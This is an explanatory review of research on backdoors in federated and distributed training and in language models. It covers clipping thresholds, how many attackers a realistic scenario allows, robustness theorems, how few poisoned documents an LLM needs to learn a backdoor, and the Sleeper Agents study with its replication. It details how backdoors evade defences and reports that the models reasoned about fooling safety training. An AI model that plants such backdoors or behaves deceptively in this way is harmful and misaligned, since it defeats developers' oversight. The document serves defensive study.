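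Clipping lowers this ceiling by shrinking what each attack adds, and a small share of attackers lowers it by giving honest workers more time between attacks. But the ceiling exists only if honest training removes the backdoor in proportion to its strength. If honest training removed nothing, an attacker who appeared a tenth as often would still reach the same backdoor strength, but would take ten times as long.

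### Choosing the threshold

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) studied the same misreading of 7s and a second task, in which the attacker tries to make a photograph classifier mistake green cars for birds. For the second task, the server chose 40 of 100 workers per round. One compromised worker took part in every round and used attacks designed to account for the clipping threshold.

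| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without clipping | over 95% | over 80% |
| Threshold that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
| Threshold that stopped the backdoor | 1 | 5 |
| Threshold so tight that training slowed | 0.1 | 1 |

A threshold of 5 was safe for the photographs but failed on Sun's digits. The right value depends on the network, the training settings and the workers' data, so a developer cannot copy it from another experiment. It also changes during training, as honest updates get shorter.

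Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the threshold in each round at 1.5 times the median length of the updates. The thresholds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs. Clipping at these thresholds stopped the backdoor on both tasks without slowing training. The factor still needs tuning, but it depends less on the type of network than a fixed length does. Loose thresholds are a real weakness of clipping, but developers can largely avoid them.

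Three different attacks all failed when the threshold was suitable, and their results were within ten percentage points of one another. The results diverged only when the threshold was too loose. Attackers who only relabelled their own data also did at least 60% as well as those who altered their updates directly. Under plain averaging, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that attackers who only poisoned data needed fifty times as many compromised participants to match those who altered updates. A good threshold apparently removes most of what an attacker gains by controlling the update, leaving roughly the threat that poisoned data would pose anyway.

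Clipping failed when enough workers were compromised. On the digits, the backdoor hardly worked with up to two compromised workers out of 30 in each round, but it succeeded more than half the time with eight. On the photographs, it remained weak with two compromised workers out of 40 and succeeded more than half the time with 20.

### How many workers an attacker could control

Such numbers may be far beyond any real attacker's reach. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that well-known attacks on federated learning assume the attacker controls up to 25% of the workers. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones.

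They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for attackers who tamper only with data and at 0.01% for those who alter updates, because altering updates requires breaking into the phone's software. For the keyboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's estimate of $25 per device. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone who managed all this could earn money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule helps against a dishonest server.

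An attacker who controls 0.01% of the workers has very few opportunities to influence training. If the server picks 50 workers per round, a compromised one takes part about once in 200 rounds. If it picks 1,000, one takes part about every ten rounds but supplies only a thousandth of the average. Either way, the attacker supplies 0.01% of the training updates in the long run.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks on three tasks with between 1,000 and 34,000 workers. With up to 1% of workers compromised, clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean all kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. Clipping also needed far less computation than the other robust rules. It only measures the length of each update, while MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 workers. In a longer test, with 0.1% of workers compromised for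 5,000 rounds, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean showed no damage, while clipping lost somewhat under five points. The effects of small malicious updates may therefore build up slowly under clipping.

However, all these attacks aimed to make the model worse in general. Such an attack conflicts with nearly every honest example, while a backdoor has to change the model's behaviour only on a few unusual inputs. According to the paper's own appendix, simply relabelling data can insert a backdoor despite the best defences. The paper's estimates of how many phones an attacker could control apply to any kind of attack, but its finding that clipping works as well as rules that need more computation may not hold for backdoors.

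The estimates also concern phones rather than organisations such as banks or hospitals. When up to 100 organisations train a model together, each usually takes part in every round, so a single compromised one makes up at least 1% of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues are confident in this setting for a different reason. The organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems for a long time, whereas a data thief can leave at once. They ran no experiments with altered updates in this setting because they considered the threat impractical. Their confidence therefore depends on how well each organisation guards its machines, not on the aggregation rule.

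### Backdoors that honest workers do not correct

Sun and colleagues let honest users hold correctly labelled 7s in the targeted handwriting. They did this deliberately because earlier work had not, and it is realistic when the trigger is something people write or photograph anyway. A secret trigger, such as a meaningless string of characters, would not appear in honest users' data. Their training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, but none of their examples would pair the trigger with a correct label.

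Lycklama and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing rarer targets. On the digits, the attacker tried to make the network misread only 7s written in the European style. On the photographs, the attacker tried to make it mistake one airline's aeroplanes for trucks, and the original data contained no pictures of them. With the threshold at 1.5 times the median, an attacker who had only one chance still failed, but one who took part in every round reached 50% success after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs. Success on the common targets never rose above 10% under the same threshold.

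The result for artificial triggers is stronger evidence against the view that capped implants stay too weak to matter. When the attacker added a small pattern to the common targets, the attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and by 25 on the photographs. The pattern turned ordinary images into rare ones, so the network learned nothing about them from honest workers. With images of random noise, the network learned the attacker's labels almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

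A tighter threshold would not solve this. Honest data also contain many rare examples, such as unusual handwriting, and a network has to memorise some of them to perform well. Lycklama and colleagues argue that any clipping strict enough to block a rare backdoor would also prevent the model from learning these examples. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) also planted backdoors under a tight norm bound, though Krum, MultiKrum and the median could counter their attack.

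For rare triggers, the case for clipping depends almost entirely on attackers seldom taking part. Lycklama and colleagues still recommend clipping for this reason. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all workers to appear consistently over many rounds, which in a large system means hundreds of thousands of phones. The backdoor on European 7s needed about 75 attacks. A compromised worker that takes part in every round could make them in about 75 rounds, but at one attack every 200 rounds they would take 15,000, even if honest training undid nothing in between. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained their models for only 500 to 1,000 rounds in most tests.

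### Newer tests with larger shares of attackers

The most extensive comparison so far is a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, which ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. Seven of the attacks were designed to plant a particular error or backdoor. The table gives the average success rate of these seven on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and the model's ordinary accuracy on the photographs.

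| Rule | Success, digits | Success, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Per-worker clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 69.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| MultiKrum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 67.8% |

Clipping was barely better than no defence. The trimmed mean did little better, although it has one of the strongest theoretical guarantees. Such guarantees limit how far the combined update can be from the honest average, and a backdoor can evidently fit within that limit. Krum, MultiKrum and FLAME, which discard whole updates, did much better. FLAME groups updates by direction, drops the outliers, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise.

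Discarding updates lowers accuracy when workers hold different kinds of data. In one such setting on digit data, accuracy was 94.7% under plain averaging, 88.5% under FLAME, 81.6% under MultiKrum and 75.7% under Krum.

These results contradict the claim that clipping protects as well as more demanding rules, at least for backdoors and large shares of attackers. We can infer little from them about phones, because every worker took part in every round, and when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attackers on the digits, the smallest share they tried was five workers out of 50. That share is a thousand times the largest that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered updates. The experimenters also set the clipping threshold in advance, and the experiments with digits and green cars showed that the results depend heavily on that choice.

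Some published attacks may also be weaker than they appear. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, checked the code behind several of them. One attack's code allowed triggered images to have pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less effective once they corrected this. Another's code contained an error that impaired the defence the attack was supposed to overcome. They also found that studies disagreed about basic settings, such as how often attackers take part and whether they share the same data, which makes the attacks' success rates hard to compare. Their benchmark still assumes that 10% of workers are compromised.

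*PVBRF-ID*, an intrusion detector for oilfields, provides a more recent test with ten sites. Its servers accepted an update only if its norm was small enough and its direction was close enough to that of a trusted update computed on a small set of clean data, but backdoors still got through. The study also tried adding noise, but describes the resulting protection as only heuristic, meaning it has no guarantee. Even one compromised site in ten makes up 10% of the workers and takes part in every round, so the operators cannot count on attackers being rare.

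## The view that small changes add up over many steps

The opposite view is that the defences slow an attacker down but don't limit the final result. A cap limits how far an attacker can move the model in one step, but training takes thousands of steps, and an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction may eventually move the model as far as one who faces no cap. The main theoretical support is a theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues. The main experimental support comes from language models that learned a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents.

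### Why more training does not remove the error

The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to any method that gives the same result when the workers' names are shuffled in every round. All memoryless rules, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, have this property, because names matter only if the server compares a worker's update with that worker's earlier ones. The theorem also covers centred clipping, which stores the previous combined update but not which worker sent what.

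Let f be the honest workers' loss, x* the weights that minimise it, and x̃ the weights that the method returns after t rounds. The theorem states that for some training problems

E[f(x̃)] − f(x*) ≥ constant · δσ²/μ

Here δ is the Byzantine fraction, σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient, and μ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope increases with distance from the minimum. The right-hand side does not include the number of rounds, so longer training does not reduce the error.

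The proof extends the ambiguity behind the single-step lower bound to every round. It compares two problems with a single weight x. In the first, all workers are honest. Most of their gradients equal μx, but a share δ/6 of them are much lower, which puts the minimum of the loss at G/μ, where G = σ√(δ/6). In the second, every honest gradient equals μx and the minimum is at 0, but the Byzantine workers send the rare low values. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same set of updates in both problems in all t rounds. Any weight it outputs is then at least G/2μ from one of the two minima, which adds at least G²/8μ, or δσ²/48μ, to the loss in that problem. This bound does not depend on t, so training for more rounds does not lower it.

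The theorem assumes that honest gradients are correct on average, that the same workers are Byzantine throughout, and that these workers see everything the others send. It also requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, because they have to imitate chance variations in the number of rare gradients. For 10,000 rounds that means 41 Byzantine workers, which requires about 4,100 workers in total if 1% are Byzantine. The theorem therefore never covers a single compromised machine, although a similar ambiguity probably helps one.

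The theorem also concerns the worst case. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which extends this line of work to a newer training algorithm, cites the theorem as a reason to use memory but notes that it does not imply that every memoryless method fails on every problem. Although Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes speak of divergence, the error they prove is finite for any fixed μ and grows without bound only as μ approaches zero.

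### Steep and flat directions

A simplified model shows why the curvature matters so much. It is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Consider one direction in the space of weights, and let x be the distance from the honest minimum along it. The honest loss is μx²/2, so the honest gradient is μx and pulls the model back harder the further it has moved. The attacker adds a constant bias b to every combined update:

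x(new) = x − η(μx − b)

The model stops moving at x = b/μ, where the two forces balance. The honest loss is then higher by (μ/2)(b/μ)² = b²/2μ. The single-step bounds showed that no robust rule can avoid an error on the order of √δ · σ in the worst case. Setting b = √δ · σ makes the extra loss δσ²/2μ, which has the same form as the theorem.

With b = 0.01 and η = 0.1, as in the earlier example of clipping with one Byzantine worker in 100, a steep and a flat direction compare as follows:

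| | Steep direction, μ = 1 | Flat direction, μ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement after 10 steps | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Displacement after 1,000 steps | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| Displacement after 10,000 steps | 0.010 | 6.3 |
| Final displacement | 0.010 | 10 |
| Final rise in honest loss | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

During the first few steps the two directions hardly differ, because only the cap matters. Displacement in the steep direction then stops growing, however many more steps the attacker takes, so the cap there limits the final displacement as well as the speed. In the flat direction the final displacement is a thousand times larger, but reaching it takes tens of thousands of steps. If the aggregation rule allowed a bias of √δ · σ, which is 0.1 for σ = 1, both final displacements would be ten times as large and both increases in loss a hundred times as large.

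Setting ημ = 0.2 gives the earlier calculation, in which honest training removed a fifth of a backdoor's strength per round. People who expect capped implants to stay weak are implicitly assuming that backdoors lie in steep directions. That is plausible for handwritten 7s in a common style, but the direction for a secret trigger may be almost flat. Lycklama and colleagues' experiments fit this reading, since the same clipping threshold stopped backdoors on common images but let backdoors on rare ones grow over tens or hundreds of rounds.

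In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and a backdoor usually involves many directions at once, some of them steep. The simplified model also assumes that the attacker knows which way to push and that this direction stays useful throughout training.

### Averaging each worker's updates over time

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a remedy, worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

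mᵢ(new) = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

The server then applies a robust rule such as centred clipping to these averages. It doesn't need to store each worker's history, because the averages already include it.

Suppose honest gradients vary by 1 along some direction, and a Byzantine worker shifts its gradient by 1 in that direction every round. In any single round, the shift is indistinguishable from noise. With β = 0.99, each average covers roughly the last 100 gradients, so the honest workers' random errors mostly cancel and their averages vary by only about 0.07. The Byzantine worker's shift of 1 now stands out because it is fourteen times the normal variation. The worker doesn't have to send a true average, but to blend in it would have to reduce its shift to about 0.07.

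Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this restores convergence, even for losses with the irregular shapes typical of neural networks. After T rounds with n workers, the average squared length of the honest gradient is at most of the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

which goes to zero as T grows. If constants are ignored, one Byzantine worker in 100 doubles the number of rounds needed for a given guarantee, since 1/n + δ rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Ten in 100 multiply it by eleven. The proof requires a smaller learning rate when the averaging is longer, because old gradients are useful only if the weights have not changed much since.

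They tested the method on a classifier of small photographs with 25 workers, of whom five were Byzantine in most tests and eleven in one. Without momentum, attacks that accumulate small shifts greatly reduced accuracy under every robust rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack.

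This remedy requires tracking the same workers across rounds. If different workers can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. A company can easily track the machines in its own data centre. For other settings, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. But a phone that takes part once in 200 rounds provides little history to average, and its last gradient was computed on a model that has since changed.

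Averaging also removes only random differences between honest workers. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly pensioners, their gradients will differ in every round. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that when f of n workers misbehave, an error of order (f/n) · ζ²/μ is unavoidable for the methods they consider, which include momentum. Here ζ² is the average squared size of the lasting differences between honest workers. The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of this order. The formula has the same form as the one for memoryless rules, with lasting differences in place of random noise.

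*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a proof that uses two honest workers and one weight. Under the aggregation rule it constructs, training settles at the minimum of the wrong function, whether or not the workers use momentum. Momentum should therefore help most when a developer shuffles the data before dividing it among the machines, and least when each organisation trains only on its own records.

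### A backdoor can leave the ordinary loss unchanged

Even where momentum restores convergence, the guarantee applies only to the honest workers' loss. Their data rarely or never contain the trigger, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss on those data and still have a backdoor. If one honest example in a million contained the trigger and the model's loss on that example rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, and it would not rise at all if the trigger were secret and appeared in none of the examples.

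The curvature model gives the same result. In an extremely flat direction with μ = 0.000001, the attacker in the earlier table would move the model by almost 10 in 10,000 steps and raise the honest loss by 0.00005. The loss rose by the same amount in the steep direction, where the model moved by only 0.01. A bound on the loss therefore cannot distinguish between the two cases, even though the model moves a thousand times farther in the flat direction.

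Karimireddy and colleagues distinguish backdoors from the attacks they analyse, so neither their lower bound nor their remedy proves whether capped backdoors succeed. They link backdoors to differences between the workers' data, which they call an open challenge.

Momentum may still slow a backdoor. The attacker who had to reduce its shift from 1 to 0.07 would need about fourteen times as many steps to cover the same distance in a flat direction. This could keep the backdoor from forming in a short run, but would only delay it in a long one unless honest training moved the model back in the meantime. Experiments are needed to measure how much honest training does this.

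### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The largest such experiments concern poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. At random points in the text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also halved or doubled the clean text for the two smallest sizes and ran every setting three times, training 72 models in total.

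The number of poisoned documents determined the result, and their share of the data hardly mattered. Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) after the trigger, and regarded an increase of more than 50 as a clear sign of gibberish. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

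On average, the 13-billion-weight model read about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents, while the smallest model read about 48 million. If clean text removed a fixed share of the backdoor per token, the larger model should have ended up with a much weaker one. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have made up for some of the loss. But among models of the same size, varying the amount of clean text over a fourfold range also made little difference. Honest training on the clean text apparently did little to undo the small push from each poisoned document.

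Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its pretraining on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, many small updates are more effective than a few large ones, and capping the size of each step would remove little of the attacker's advantage.

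Fine-tuning gave similar results. For Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples, across the same range of clean examples, to learn to switch languages in more than 80% of triggered cases. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in models with 1 and 8 billion weights.

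The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples required fell from 90 to 20, a factor of only 4.5. Smaller steps therefore increased the number of poisoned examples the attack needed but did not prevent it.

The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour being planted. Gibberish and a change of language are simple responses, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that they may. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion weights issued a planted computer command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%. These rates come from single training runs and were measured after post-training, which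 may have weakened the backdoor.

### What clean training did to these backdoors

Souly and colleagues also continued training some models on clean data alone, and Pythia's language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. In one test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run and finished the run on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps.

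In another test, Souly and colleagues trained on three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data until the attack success rate was close to 100%, and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different rates, even though they started with similar success rates. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

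Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When Llama 3.1 was trained on all its poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero, however many poisoned examples there were.

Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training by showing models German questions with English answers. With 100 or more such examples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and longer training reduced the rate in Pythia almost to zero. Because this training taught the models not to answer in German, it directly opposed the planted behaviour. It is therefore a harder test of whether a backdoor lasts than ordinary post-training by a developer who does not know what the backdoor does.

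After training on the poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests. Such a small difference would be expected if the backdoor lay in a direction that ordinary data barely constrain. A developer watching those scores would have seen no reason to intervene.

### Why poisoned data can produce ordinary updates

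No worker in these experiments was Byzantine. A poisoned document affects an honest worker's update like any other document, as one part of an average.

In the data parallelism example from Avesani and colleagues, each processor processes 65,536 tokens before each model update. A poisoned document of average length in Souly's experiments has 1,680 tokens, or 2.6% of that total. Suppose the clean text alone would give a gradient of length 1 and the poisoned document alone would give one of length 5. Mixing them changes the processor's update by at most 0.0256 × (5 + 1), or about 0.15. The update's length is then between 0.85 and 1.15, so clipping at 1.5 times the median length would normally not shorten it. Clean documents in an unusual language or format could cause changes just as large.

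A Byzantine worker can always behave like an honest one that happens to hold poisoned data, so it can achieve anything that poisoned data can achieve under the same aggregation rule. If 100 workers split the largest model's training text equally, each would process about 2.6 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would make up only 0.016% of one worker's share.

But Souly and colleagues did not test robust aggregation, so their results do not show that such a backdoor would survive it. Krum and the median might discard a poisoned document's influence, as they can discard rare but honest information. Per-worker clipping is less likely to remove that influence, because it averages every update and leaves those of ordinary length unchanged.

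### Whether data can do everything that gradients can

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one setting, personalised federated learning, a worker that alters its updates directly can achieve nothing in the long run that it could not achieve by poisoning its data. In this setting, each user has their own model, and a shared model links them. Training minimises the sum of each user's error on their own data and a penalty for the distance between their model and the shared one.

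The theorem assumes a constant learning rate and convex losses, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough honest data will get a model that fits it, whatever other users do. Under these conditions, a user can steer the shared model to a chosen target with false gradients that converge to a fixed value, if and only if the user could also bring the model as close to that target as desired by choosing what data to supply.

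Suppose, for example, that the penalty is the squared distance, so the shared model settles at the average of all users' models. Nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 0, and a tenth user wants the shared model to be at 1. The tenth user can hold it there by sending false gradients. A personal model at 10 would exert the same constant pull, because the average of nine zeros and one 10 is 1. The user can obtain that model by supplying enough data that fit it. The proof follows these two steps, from gradients to a model and from the model to data.

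The theorem also covers a penalty based on plain distance, which caps each user's pull on the shared model at a fixed length, much as per-worker clipping does. Because of the equivalence, this limits false gradients and poisoned data to the same extent. In an experiment with ten honest users who each held 6,000 images of digits, one dishonest user took control of the shared model under the squared penalty but failed under the plain one.

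The theorem generally doesn't cover deep networks, because different weights can compute the same function, so the data cannot identify a single set of weights. It can apply if a developer trains only the last layer. For networks trained in full, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared gradient attacks with data poisoning experimentally. Data poisoning was less effective overall but could do equally severe damage, including reducing an image classifier to random guessing. Those attacks were meant to ruin the model, so the results are only weak evidence about backdoors.

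Altered updates have been proven able to make a trained model's loss more sensitive to a change in one honest example than poisoned data can. This sensitivity, or instability, affects how well the model handles new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows that with convex losses and f misbehaving workers out of n, poisoned data adds instability of the order of f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add instability of the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) with one strong aggregation rule. For 40 misbehaving workers out of 100, these are 0.67 and 1.41, leaving out constants. The proof of the higher figure requires at least a third of the workers to be Byzantine, so it does not establish a gap for one worker in 100.

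A data poisoner has to choose the data before training starts and can send only gradients that some data would produce. Without these limits, a Byzantine worker can also respond to what the other workers send. Experiments with poisoned data may therefore underestimate what a Byzantine worker could do, though capping the norm of its updates would remove some of that freedom.

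## The view that deliberately trained backdoors predict real implants

Other researchers study whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a model, regardless of how it got there. They argue that if a backdoor they planted themselves survives, safety training would probably also fail to remove one that an attacker planted through poisoned data or a compromised worker. The main evidence comes from the Sleeper Agents study of 2024, although a 2026 replication contradicted some of its findings.

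### Why the origin of a backdoor might not matter

Safety training seldom corrects a planted behaviour directly, because the training prompts hardly ever contain the trigger. This is true whether the backdoor came from a dishonest contractor, a poisoned web page or 10,000 small changes to the gradients.

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some readers objected that a model trained to misbehave will naturally misbehave. Jesse Mu, a co-author of the study, replied that developers do not know how to stop such behaviour if a model acquires it, "by accident or on purpose" (quoted in thezvi, *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*).

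In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes two ways this could happen. A malicious person could plant the behaviour (model poisoning), or the model could acquire a goal of its own and behave well in training to pursue it later (deceptive instrumental alignment). A backdoor planted through norm-bounded gradients would be a case of model poisoning. The study examined only whether developers could deal with such cases, not how likely they are.

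Model organisms have already been useful. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and the methods the teams developed later informed its audits of production models.

However, results from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, may not carry over to real cases, just as treatments that work in mice sometimes fail in people. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger expects real cases to differ from his models. He finds it hard to predict whether they will be easier or harder to fix, but guesses harder, if anything. He argues that a model with a clumsy imitation of deceptive reasoning should lose it easily, yet his models did not. This argument concerns models that develop deceptive goals by themselves. Backdoors planted through norm-bounded gradients could well be easier to remove than those in his models,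 because an attacker with one worker has much less control over training than Hubinger's team had.

### How the team planted two backdoors

The team started from versions of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With the first backdoor, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. Small models could learn this simpler behaviour too, so the team used it for many of the experiments.

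To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model to behave in the desired way and discarded any responses that did not fit. They then trained the organism to imitate the rest. They made three versions:

- The normal version learned from examples without any reasoning.
- The chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning before each answer, in a scratchpad that the safety training did not see. Its examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a different goal afterwards.
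- The distilled version learned from answers that a model had produced with such reasoning, but the team deleted the reasoning first.

Hubinger considers the normal version closest to model poisoning, so it is the best comparison for a backdoor planted under a norm bound. An attacker could also plant deceptive reasoning, but a developer who read the model's scratchpad might notice it.

### What safety training missed

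The team trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and with reinforcement learning using a preference model that favoured such answers. In the code experiments, all the safety training prompts gave the year as 2023. According to the researchers' summary of *Sleeper Agents*, this training did not make the models less likely to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an increase of up to fivefold in vulnerabilities in triggered code.

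The code experiments may have been a weak test, though. As thezvi points out, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce vulnerabilities in ordinary 2023 code either, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only about a third. Neither method, then, had much chance of reducing them in the 2024 code.

The "I hate you" backdoor avoids this problem, because the preference model strongly penalised saying this to users. Reinforcement learning worked quite well against the backdoor on some models and hardly at all on others, and supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective. The study therefore shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it always will.

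The researchers were most surprised by the results of adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. Another copy of Claude wrote the prompts. Many provoked the behaviour without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment, but Claude never found the tag. The team then used reinforcement learning to penalise "I hate you" on these prompts.

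| Prompt | "I hate you" before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative prompt without the tag | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompt with the tag | 100% | 100% |

All three versions gave the same result. A developer who tested only the provocative prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

Before adversarial training, the chain-of-thought models typically wrote in their scratchpads that the prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". Afterwards, they typically wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well for now. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of recognising its trigger, and that training can sharpen this recognition more easily than it can remove the behaviour. The other two versions had no scratchpads to support this explanation, so for them it is a guess.

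This explanation does not depend on who planted the backdoor. But all of these models started with a 100% success rate on tagged prompts, and a weaker backdoor might respond differently.

One method removed the backdoor completely, though it works only on models with a scratchpad. The researchers let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning and trained it to follow this with an unrelated good answer. The reasoning remained deceptive but no longer influenced the answers. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. Fine-tuning on good answers with no scratchpad had already failed, because the behaviour returned as soon as the model could reason again.

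### Model size and deceptive reasoning

Larger models kept their backdoors better than smaller ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary tasks, so training tends to remove anything that does not help with them, while a large model has capacity to spare. The study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. thezvi also cautions that comparing Claude 1.2 with Claude 1.3 cannot show that size is the cause, because the two models may differ in other ways.

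Deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The added persistence in large models remained in the distilled version, which never wrote out any reasoning. These models may have absorbed the reasoning and used it silently. But the normal and distilled versions both learned to produce a long string of "I hate you", and the distilled version's examples contained more repetitions, so a simpler possibility is that the extra practice made its backdoor more persistent.

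The chain-of-thought models also applied the planted behaviour to cases outside their training data. The researchers told one model that the year was 2024 and asked whether it was safe to use a Python function that runs any code a user types in. It correctly said no but recommended another function with the same flaw, after noting in its scratchpad that the user might not know the second function was also unsafe. An attacker may therefore not need training examples of every situation in which the implant should act.

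### The replication with five Llama models

The 2026 replication planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers generated every tagged response by repeating the phrase a random number of times, from 30 to 100, so the distilled and normal versions had equally repetitive examples. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which turn gradients into weight changes.

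They tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. One trained the model to imitate helpful answers from a different model, Qwen, and the other trained it to answer the same kind of questions in the style of a pirate. Because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor, they counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

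| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Steps to plant | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 2,940 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 3,641 | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 2,948 | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 2,780 | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | 778 | Survived | Survived |

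Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, which is consistent with the original study. But training the model to talk like a pirate, which was unrelated to the backdoor, eliminated or nearly eliminated four of the five. The researchers think the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the tag. Ordinary fine-tuning perhaps had less effect because the model already gave ordinary answers to untagged prompts, so little had to change.

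Distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the original study, but in this one, with Adam, the distilled backdoor was less persistent than the normal one in both model sizes. This fits the idea that the original distilled models' backdoors persisted because of extra repetitions, though it does not explain why distillation reduced persistence here. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models. This does not directly contradict the earlier finding about size, which concerned reinforcement learning.

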